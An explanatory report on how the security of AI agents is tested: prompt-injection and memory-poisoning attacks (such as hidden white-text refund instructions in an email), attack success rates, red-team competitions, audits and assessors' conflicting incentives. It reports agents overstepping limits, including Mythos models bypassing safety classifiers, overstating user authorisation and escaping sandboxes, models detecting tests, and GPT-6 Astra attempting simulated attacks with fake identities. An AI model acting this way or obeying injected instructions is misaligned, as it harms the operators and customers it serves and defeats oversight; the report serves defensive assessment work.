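# Self-Assessment and Independent Assessment of AI Agent Security

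## What is assessed when an AI agent's security is tested, and by whom?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending email, running code or making payments. Security assessments test whether an attacker can turn an agent against the people it serves, and whether it stays within its permissions when nobody attacks it. Most of what the public knows about either comes from the companies that build or sell agents. For example, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house for its *System Card* (2026), which it published in September with its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Such in-house work is self-assessment, whereas independent assessment comes from a third party whose income, position and freedom to publish do not depend on the result.

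An AI agent often involves two companies. The developer trains the model or builds the agent, and the operator uses the agent in its own business. Suppose an online retailer has a customer-service agent that reads incoming email, looks up orders and issues refunds. The retailer is the operator. It rents the underlying model from a developer and wants to know whether the agent is safe to leave running overnight.

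### How an agent can fail

Tricking the retailer's agent takes money out of the account, whereas tricking a chatbot only produces bad text that a person still has to act on. A request for information from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI (2026)) described agents as able to act on real-world systems and open to hijacking, backdoor attacks and other exploits. Agents also share some risks with other software. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* mentions faulty login checks and memory errors, which security staff have long known how to look for.

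In prompt injection, a less familiar attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent obeys them. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, explains that this works because the model has no firm boundary between instructions it should trust and data it should only process. For example, a customer might email the retailer about a broken lamp and add, in white text on a white background below the complaint, an instruction to refund the customer's last ten purchases. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand companies without choosing a particular victim.

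The agent may also give no sign that anything happened. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) counted most attacks as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and concealed it in its final reply. In one of their scenarios, a spoofed marketing email leads an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Staff at the retailer who read only the agent's daily report would miss such an attack.

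A second failure, data leakage, often results from injection. The Frontier Model Forum uses a rule of thumb that practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": an agent is most at risk of leaking private data when it can access that data, reads content from strangers and can send messages out. The retailer's agent does all three, and would be little use for customer service otherwise. The retailer can still restrict whom the agent can message, for instance by letting it write only to the address on the order.

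An agent's tools create further security risks. An attacker may get the agent to call a legitimate tool with the wrong values, for example to send a refund to someone else's card, or may corrupt the tool itself. A tool's output goes straight into the model's context, so a compromised parcel-tracking service could inject instructions as easily as a customer could. Attackers can also plant a false note in an agent's memory, such as "this customer never needs a receipt", which then affects its decisions long after the email that planted it is gone.

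In the last kind of failure, no attacker is involved, and an agent can exceed its permissions because it is trying to finish the job. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions from internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated that incident low in severity. The retailer's agent, for example, might have a refund limit of £100 but pay an insistent customer £180 in two parts.

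### What an attack success rate measures

Assessors usually report resistance to attack as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated test conditions. Dziemian and colleagues describe one such test, a competition in which Gray Swan, a security company, invited the public to act as a red team, meaning people or programs that attack a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, in 41 scenarios that included shopping, email and coding, and succeeded 8,648 times. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded.

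A percentage like this means little without the test conditions. The results below all come from Anthropic's September report and concern one model, Claude Fable 5.1. The "probes" are an extra safeguard that checks a tool's output before the model acts on it.

| Test | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios with any success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from public competitions, 1 attempt | Off | 0.1% | – |
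| The same attacks, up to 15 attempts | Off | 1.0% (chance of at least one success) | – |
| Coding, earlier automated attacker | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by screen and mouse | Off | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing, with a further check on the agent's actions | On | 0% | 0 of 110 |

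Much of the spread comes from differences in the attackers' knowledge and skill. The automated attacker in the coding tests had trained on the same 40 scenarios Anthropic then used to measure it, a setup Anthropic calls highly permissive. In the public competition, participants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a stranger writing to the retailer knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound, though only for single-message attacks. Their test did not cover attackers who can read the agent's answer and try again with a better message, as a real customer can.

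The number of attempts matters as much. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work through a case in which a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 98% over 392 attempts. The case comes from a published study that compared a best-of-392 rate for its own attack method with a single-attempt rate for a rival method. By the same arithmetic, an attacker with a 0.1% chance per email would have a 39% chance of at least one bad refund after 500 emails, so a reported rate of 0.1% is close to useless without the number of attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since attacks hardly ever succeed in some scenarios, and a retailer that watches its inbox might notice the 500 emails.

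In the table, the safeguard probes cut the stronger attacker's successes from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts. With 200 attempts per scenario, however, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Which figure matters more to the retailer depends on whether it would catch an attacker after the first few failures.

A useful report of an attack success rate has to identify the whole configuration tested, not just the model. In July 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduced a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's September figure for the same model is 4.8%. In between, the report had added nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and some requests now fell back to an older model. Such fallbacks can decide the result. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of the requests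 sent to Fable 5.1 went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Someone or something must also decide whether each attack worked. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both measures 60% for one and 46% for the other. The effect is worse when attacks are rare. With a true rate of 0.1%, a judge that misreads one failure in a hundred would report about 1.1%, nearly all of it error. Their cases come from jailbreaking, where an attacker persuades a model to answer a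 forbidden request, and judging such answers is partly a matter of opinion. Agent tests have an advantage here, because a program can check whether the refund went out.

### Who is responsible for which part

None of the rates in the table was measured on the retailer's agent. The developer tested its model on coding, browsing and other general tasks, and has never seen the retailer's refund tool. The retailer can send the model as many test emails as it likes, but it won't learn from them how the developer trained the model or when the next update will change its behaviour.

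The Frontier Model Forum's brief divides the work roughly as follows. Developers should anticipate how others will use their models, and train and defend them against injection, memory poisoning and tool misuse. Operators, which the brief calls deployers, should confine the agent to a sandbox, give it the least access the job requires, watch for odd behaviour and keep logs. Tool suppliers and users have smaller shares. The brief comes from the developers' side and leaves operators a good deal to do, but the split has a technical reason. A model's resistance to injection is probabilistic, whereas a limit on what the refund tool will pay is ordinary code that an email cannot override. With a £100 cap, a successful injection costs the retailer £100, and without one it could cost far more.

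So each company may honestly assess its own part and leave untested how the parts work together. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, that an audit of a company further down the chain is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model it builds on. Conversely, a clean audit of the developer would not show that the retailer had set a refund cap. Assessing the two together is harder than assessing either alone. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that each step from model to system to several agents adds sources of variance to the result.

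### First, second and third parties

At least six kinds of assessor might judge the retailer's agent: the developer's own testers, the retailer's security staff, a red team hired by either company, a certifier, an insurer and a government institute. The terms for classifying them come from older industries. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard, defines a first-party assessment as one done by the organisation that provides the thing being assessed or is itself being assessed. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the thing, such as a buyer. A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest.

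Whether a tester is a first or second party depends on what is being tested. The retailer's security staff are a second party when they test the model before signing a contract, because they are a customer checking a supplier. If the same staff test the finished agent that the retailer offers to its shoppers, they are a first party and the test is a self-assessment.

People most often misclassify the work of hired red teams. Under the standard's definition, outsiders who act for the provider and under its control are doing first-party work, regardless of whose name is on the report, and outsiders whom a buyer controls are doing second-party work. The standard even counts investors in a product as first parties. Being a separate company is therefore not enough to make an assessor independent, and the further conditions for independence are disputed.

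The certifier is a third party if it is independent of both companies. A government institute is harder to classify, because ISO/IEC lists consumer-protection regulators and government purchasing offices among the organisations that represent users, which makes them second parties. Its examples do not include insurers. The retailer's insurer neither built the agent nor uses it, but pays if it fails, so it has good reason to want an accurate assessment. It may not be able to get one alone. Brundage and colleagues argue that insurers need verified, standardised data from audits before they can price these risks, and note that some now exclude harm from AI altogether.

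Assessments can mix the categories. Gray Swan ran the public competition, but AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute sponsored it, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the resulting paper.

### Testing, auditing, certification and accreditation

These four words describe different acts, and companies benefit from blurring the differences between them. Testing means determining a characteristic of something by a set procedure. Sending the retailer's agent 1,000 poisoned emails and counting the refunds is a test. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) stress in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a US government primer, that a test does not include a statement that the thing tested meets a requirement, though it can provide evidence for such a statement.

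An audit compares evidence with requirements set beforehand. The retailer's auditor might check that the refund cap exists, that the logs are complete and that only two named employees can change the agent's instructions. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" broadly to mean a systematic examination of a company's activities, records, technologies and claims, so an audit in their sense can include many tests.

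Certification is a third party's statement that a system or organisation meets a named standard. When a company makes the same statement about itself, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. The table of roles in StandardsPortal's *conformity assessment approaches* likewise lets a manufacturer test, inspect and declare, but never certify. A certificate's value depends heavily on what the standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard that covered the cord but not the heating element would not show buyers that the pot is electrically safe. A certificate that covered the model but not the refund tool would have the same defect. Certificates also go out of date quickly in this field, where Brundage and colleagues expect some findings to become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

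Accreditation is a statement by a higher body that an assessor is competent and impartial enough to do a specific kind of assessment. This check matters when an assessor makes a mistake that readers of its reports cannot detect. For example, Gray Swan itself discovered that in its work for earlier Anthropic reports, runs labelled "without thinking" had used the model's extended reasoning because a default setting had changed. A retailer reading those reports could not have found the mistake, and would have had to rely on someone with the authority to inspect Gray Swan's work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still proposing that policymakers create an accrediting body for auditors of frontier AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

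## How reliable are developers' own security tests of agents?

One way to judge a developer's attack success rate is to compare it with the rate outside testers achieved against the same system. In the best-known comparisons, the outside testers' rate is far higher, though in a few it is lower. Most of the difference seems to come from testing methods rather than from who employs the testers.

### Retests by stronger attackers

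*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve jailbreak and prompt-injection defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Some of the defences added instructions to the model's prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some put a separate filter before or after the model, and some relied on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly didn't know about. Against each defence, the team chose whichever of its attack methods looked most promising. The methods ranged from automated search to a contest with more than 500 human participants, and all of them used the result of one attempt to improve the next.

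Two of the prompt-based defences let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public test suite for agents, but more than 95% of the attacks adapted to beat them. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters, let through 71% of adapted attacks. One of the hidden checks failed 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% when the attacker had read how it worked.

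These are worst-case figures, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power and gave the attacking program feedback from the filters' confidence scores, which a stranger emailing the retailer would never see. Many of the defences came from research papers, so the study is better evidence about how designers of defences test their work than about how developers test whole agents.

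Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-wrote the study, and one of the filters the team broke, Model Armor, is a Google product. People who work for AI companies can evidently run a severe test and publish an embarrassing result.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an earlier retest, from January 2025, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. Its staff used AgentDojo to attack an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting such attacks. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI staff and the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the tasks in one simulated office, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time, and the new attacks also succeeded in three other simulated settings.

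Anthropic has since replaced the model many times, so the test's 81% result is no guide to any current agent. The design of the test remains more useful than that result. The testers held tasks back, so they could not have tuned their attacks to the cases they scored, whereas the automated attacker in Anthropic's coding tests could. The 11% was misleading because it correctly measured only the attacks available at the time.

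By 2026 public competitions had become the main form of large outside retest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* justifies them on the grounds that real attackers keep looking for new attacks and fit them to particular targets, so tests have to keep changing too. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed was the first of a series. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week bug bounty, a contest with prizes for finding flaws, that targets agents in the software customers use, whereas the earlier rounds used simulated scenarios.

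A recurring competition could become another fixed test if developers trained on all the attacks it produced. Gray Swan therefore gives the full data only to the British and American government institutes. Each developer gets the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Gray Swan keeps the rest for future testing.

### How an honest test can mislead

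Suppose the developer of the retailer's agent runs 300 independent attacks, none succeeds, and it accurately reports an observed success rate of 0%. That result is still just compatible with a real rate of 1%, because the chance of 300 failures in a row would then be 0.99^300, or about 5%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 further attacks would succeed is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

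If all *n* attempted attacks fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 failed attacks and no successes. The Decoder reported that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

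The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, but an attacker has good reason to use different ones. However many times old attacks fail, the results put no upper limit on how often new ones will succeed. Repeating the fixed attacks against the prompt-based defences that Nasr and colleagues broke would have kept producing a success rate of about 1%.

The result of a test with fixed attacks also depends on which models the attacks were collected from. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their competition against every model. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, whereas those that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A developer with a strong model can therefore get an attack success rate near zero by testing it with attacks collected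 from weak ones.

A developer might even overestimate its agent's security without noticing. The 95 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues released to the public worked on Qwen3 VL but failed on every closed model. Withholding the others was responsible, since publishing them would have helped real attackers, but a developer of one of those closed models who used the public set as a test would have given itself a perfect score.

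Other choices can change a figure as much as the choice of attacks can. The table compares a lower and a higher figure for the same model or competition. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from Dziemian and colleagues.

| Choice | Tested | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
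| Number of attempts | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% (1 attempt) | 63% (100 attempts) |
| Kind of task | Claude Opus 4.6, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% (coding) | 78.6% (graphical interface) |
| Added safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6, 200 attempts, graphical interface | 57.1% (on) | 78.6% (off) |
| What counts as success | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% (harmful action, concealed from the user) | about 16% (harmful action) |
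| What counts as an attempt | All 13 models in the competition | 3.2% (every try) | 12.8% (only tries submitted for judging) |

In the test in the last row, participants could try an attack, read the agent's reply and submit the attack for judging only if it looked promising. Dividing the 8,648 successes by all 271,588 tries gives 3.2%, and dividing them by the 67,634 submissions gives 12.8%. Both rates are correct, but the first includes a lot of experimenting, while the second is closer to how often an attack works when the attacker has chosen it carefully. A reader who sees only "attack success rate" cannot tell which one it is.

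Treating repeated attempts as independent can badly overstate an attacker's chances. Under that assumption, the single-attempt success rate of 4.7% against Opus 4.5 would rise to about 99% after 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63%. In CAISI's test, making 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, so there too the agent kept resisting some of the tasks. Developers can find out how much repetition helps an attacker only by testing repeated attempts.

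A further difficulty with testing what an agent does on its own, with no attacker involved, is that the agent may detect the test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

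Some of the fall from 21% to 3.1% may therefore reflect behaviour that improved only during tests. Using an outside assessor does not solve this, since a model can detect an outsider's test too.

### Developers' figures beside outside figures

The chart that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 showed a 4.7% success rate for a single attack on Gray Swan's benchmark, while participants in the public competition succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts. If developers routinely understated their agents' weaknesses, outside figures for the same models should be consistently higher, but here the outside figure is lower. The gap is not a measure of Anthropic's honesty, because the benchmark uses what Gray Swan considers very strong attacks, while the competition counted every attempt, including beginners' first tries.

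OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is not clearly more flattering than a competitor's. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI reported in August 2026 that 3.77% of the prompt injections it tried on Sol succeeded. A month earlier, as Schneier on Security noted, Anthropic had reported an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts for Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark. But if each attempt had a 3.77% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 44% of the time.

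The companies' disagreement over how the models rank is more troubling. Anthropic found that Sol resisted attacks better than the other GPT-5.6 models, but in OpenAI's tests Sol did worst, with Terra at 3.32% and Luna at 2.94%. The differences in OpenAI's figures are small and the two companies used different attacks, so both rankings may be accurate for their own tests. A retailer choosing among the three models would still get opposite advice about Sol.

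OpenAI's headline result for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, contrasts with outsiders' findings. OpenAI said it had built a new test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objected that the announcement had left out less favourable results. In independent evaluations, Astra had attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain open-source software and had created fake identities. Socket sells security products, which gives it a reason to be alarmed, but the results it cited were in OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures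 does not establish reliability across settings. The same model had a 0% result on one test and serious failures on another.

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had run its internal safety and misalignment evaluations on the other's publicly released models, and both published the results. OpenAI's tests covered jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming (pursuing a goal hidden from users), and how models prioritize conflicting instructions, a problem closely related to prompt injection.

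An exercise like this addresses one weakness of self-assessment. A developer that runs the same internal tests on model after model may end up training its models to pass them, even unintentionally, while a competitor's tests haven't shaped that training. But the exercise mainly tested models' behavior rather than whole agents under attack, and it covered only models already released to customers. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out. The swap also required two competitors to agree to it.

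### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Attack rates are one part of a developer's self-assessment. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it uses test results, monitoring data and staff opinion to argue that its models are very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through their own actions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports, and its reviews are the most detailed public record of an outsider checking a developer's reasoning.

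The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low and found the evidence clear and reasonably complete. But it thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how well monitoring would work, because a model could do simple misaligned reasoning without this being obvious in the tests.

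METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 showed weaker agreement. METR again accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it found significant problems in the analysis behind it. For example, Anthropic's search for hidden goals relied on artificial scenarios, which the model might have recognised as artificial. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.

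The other problem was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and wrote that none believed the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. But at first, three had said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up. METR pointed out that the follow-up might have put pressure on them, and recommended that Anthropic build proper tests instead.

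METR also acknowledged that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Its agreement therefore rested partly on evidence that was not available before release.

The review improved the report. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent Anthropic a draft of the review on 25 February. Anthropic had revised the report by 3 March, which led METR to withdraw two significant and six minor criticisms. Anthropic told METR privately about flaws in one of Anthropic's tests of covert behaviour, which had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes elsewhere in the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but did not use it. Its check before publication led METR to reword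 one minor point.

METR (2026) went further in May, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI models automating research. Anthropic had argued that the resulting catastrophic risk was very low, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Staff surveys were again a weak point. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and referred to its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. These criticisms do not show that the risk was high.

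In November 2026, METR disputed the accuracy of Anthropic's public August risk report, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had compared the public version with a private version and internal data, and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration" in the company's AI development. Readers could not have found this discrepancy from the public report alone. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

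### The case for testing by insiders

One advantage of developers' own testing is that their attackers may now be stronger than anyone else's. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 against GPT-Red, an AI model it had built to attack other models, on an internal copy of the scenarios from the Gray Swan competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, and human red-teamers in 13%. A year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found the reverse on a selected set of scenarios, where people succeeded in all of them and an automated search in 69%. The targets and rules differed, so the two results don't measure a trend exactly. But an outside assessor without anything like GPT-Red could easily report a lower and less accurate attack success rate than the developer would.

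Insiders also know how the model was trained, which defences it has and what changed recently. Nasr and colleagues advise academic researchers to spend time attacking their own defences, because the designer of a defence is often in the best position to find its weaknesses. A developer can test its model before anyone outside has seen it and fix problems the same day, whereas an outsider usually has to report a problem and wait for someone else to fix it.

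These strengths carry a risk, because a model can learn to resist one attacker and remain vulnerable to others. Nasr and colleagues therefore warn against treating any automated attack as the target for a defence. By August 2026 only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's higher-priority instructions, still worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. That could mean that OpenAI had made Sol very robust, or that Sol had become good at resisting GPT-Red in particular. Testing Sol with an independent attacker that uses different methods is the obvious way to find out. The Frontier Model Forum, although it represents developers, also regards outside assessment as a complement to internal testing.

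### Dishonesty, weak effort or method?

The largest gaps in this evidence come from how the tests were done. The designers whose defences Nasr and colleagues broke had measured how well those defences coped with existing attacks, as was common practice in the field. Some developers also publish unfavourable results, as Anthropic did with the 56.87% success rate for the stronger attacker in its coding tests.

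It is hard to tell whether a security test is weak because of low effort or poor method, because a good adaptive attack takes skilled people and a lot of computing power, while running a list of old attacks takes very little of either. Nasr and colleagues found that even researchers who used automated attacks tended to take them from earlier work, without adapting them to the defence, and to run them with little computing power. A developer that does the same may correctly believe that it is following normal practice.

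Some cases fit neither explanation as well. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's latest system card, criticised the company's judgement that its use of the new model had not doubled the pace of its AI progress. Doubling is a threshold that triggers further obligations under Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic estimated a factor of 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28), and 32 of 100 re-runs of the calculation gave 2 or more. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

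The staff survey and the launch of GPT-6 Astra followed much the same pattern. In all three cases, the company put mixed evidence in a long technical document and drew the more comfortable conclusion where most people would look. This wasn't fabrication, and a patient reader could catch it. But each time the choice favoured the company, as one would expect from its commercial interests, so it wasn't a neutral error of method either.

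Of the possible explanations, this evidence is least able to test outright dishonesty. Anthropic and OpenAI publish a great deal and let outsiders examine at least some of their work. A developer that invented its results would probably do neither, so its agents would be missing from most of the comparisons above.

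## Why do developers, operators, assessors and red teams have conflicting incentives?

Everyone who tests an agent, or pays for the test, has something to gain or lose from the result. Developers usually prefer a mild finding, but a company that sells a defence against prompt injection does better out of an alarming one, and several parties have reasons to want both. For the retailer's refund agent, the main incentives look roughly like this:

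| Party | What it gains from a mild finding | What it gains from a severe finding |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | An on-time release, fewer lost sales | A chance to fix the flaw before an attack |
| Operator | A certificate to show customers | Fewer losses, a better bargain with the developer |
| Internal red team | Good relations with colleagues | A reason for its budget |
| Hired red team | Another contract from the same client | Sales of further tests or of a defence |
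| Bounty hunter | Nothing | A prize |
| Certifier | Renewal | Trust among people who rely on its certificates |
| Insurer | A new customer | A higher premium, or grounds to refuse a claim |
| Nonprofit assessor | Continued access, friendly relations | Attention, and donors who worry about AI |

### Developers and operators

A severe finding just before launch can make a developer miss its release date. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) puts the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months. According to a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, they often need at least 20 business days, nearly half of that gap. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, got four business days with GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI had agreed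 to five. Such a short deadline makes assessors less likely to find a severe problem, even if no one suppresses their findings.

Liability gives developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason not to look too hard for flaws. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* notes that certification under Connecticut's new pilot scheme would help companies in court, though not shield them entirely. A report of a flaw that the company then left unfixed would help the plaintiff. But accidents also lead to lawsuits. Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel installer, sued Google for $110 million over erroneous search results, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions*. Developers therefore benefit from finding serious flaws early and keeping the findings private, which fits the pattern of severe internal tests and reassuring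 public headlines.

The retailer pays for every fraudulent refund, so its security staff want an accurate test, but its sales staff want a certificate. If customers can't tell a lax certificate from a strict one, either will serve the sales staff equally well, and the lax one is probably cheaper. An operator can also carry out a legally required audit and change very little. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the US digital-rights group CDT, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

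### Red teams and bounty hunters

Members of an internal red team need their colleagues to give them access, fix what they find and support their promotion. Any shares they hold may lose value if a bad result delays a launch. A team that never finds anything might lose its budget, so it has some reason to find flaws, preferably ones that colleagues can fix quickly.

Even a strict internal team may lack authority. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, had an internal group to hold its auditors to high standards. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) recount in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that Andersen's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on the Enron account.

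Employees may also worry about talking to outsiders. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. One of the two wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. Whichever account is right, such fear could keep findings inside the company.

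A hired red team wants the client to hire it again, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. If it also sells a defence, it benefits from alarming results before the sale and reassuring results afterwards, when it tests whether its own product worked.

Large consulting firms can have more at stake in the client's success than in the assessment. Accenture is Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with nearly the access of an employee. Anthropic pays it directly, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. That group promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses, so a harsh evaluation could hurt a product that another part of Accenture is helping to sell. NPR found that neither company's announcement mentioned the possible conflict.

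Bug bounties reverse the usual incentive, because a bounty hunter earns nothing by reporting that an agent is safe. They are long established in software security. Freedom to Tinker's report on a 2024 workshop noted that general-purpose AI did not yet have comparable incentives for outside testers, though bounties for agents have since appeared.

A bug hunter who earns a prize per finding has reason to exaggerate a flaw's severity, split one flaw into several reports, and concentrate on the targets that pay best for the least work. The company paying the prizes has the opposite incentive when it decides which reports deserve one. A clear test of success, such as whether the attack made the agent issue a refund, settles many of these disputes.

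How much the retailer can learn from a bounty that draws no reports depends on the size of the prize. Suppose it offers $2,000 per flaw and hunters value their time at $50 an hour. They will stop looking once they expect the next flaw to take more than 40 hours to find. A thief who values time at the same rate and could steal $100,000 through that flaw would have reason to search for up to 2,000 hours. If no reports come in, the retailer can conclude that hunters don't expect to find a flaw within 40 hours, but not that there are no flaws.

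### Certifiers, insurers and nonprofits

Under most of the schemes that AI Frontiers reviews, developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them, so certifiers would depend on renewals. Financial auditing has long worked this way, and Moore and colleagues cite research showing that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. They also describe "low-balling", in which an auditor charges little for the audit to win more profitable work later. By 1999 the major accounting firms earned 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits from services other than audits.

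An insurer wants an accurate assessment because it pays if the agent fails. The Institute for Law & AI argues that once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains from anything that makes an accident less likely. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* adds that insurers want companies to adopt AI, which would give them a new market, so they have little reason to exaggerate the danger of AI in general.

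But an insurer's interests change over the course of the contract. While competing for the retailer's business, it may overlook weak controls if it expects to raise the premium later. Once the retailer files a claim, the insurer gains by showing that the retailer had let its refund cap lapse.

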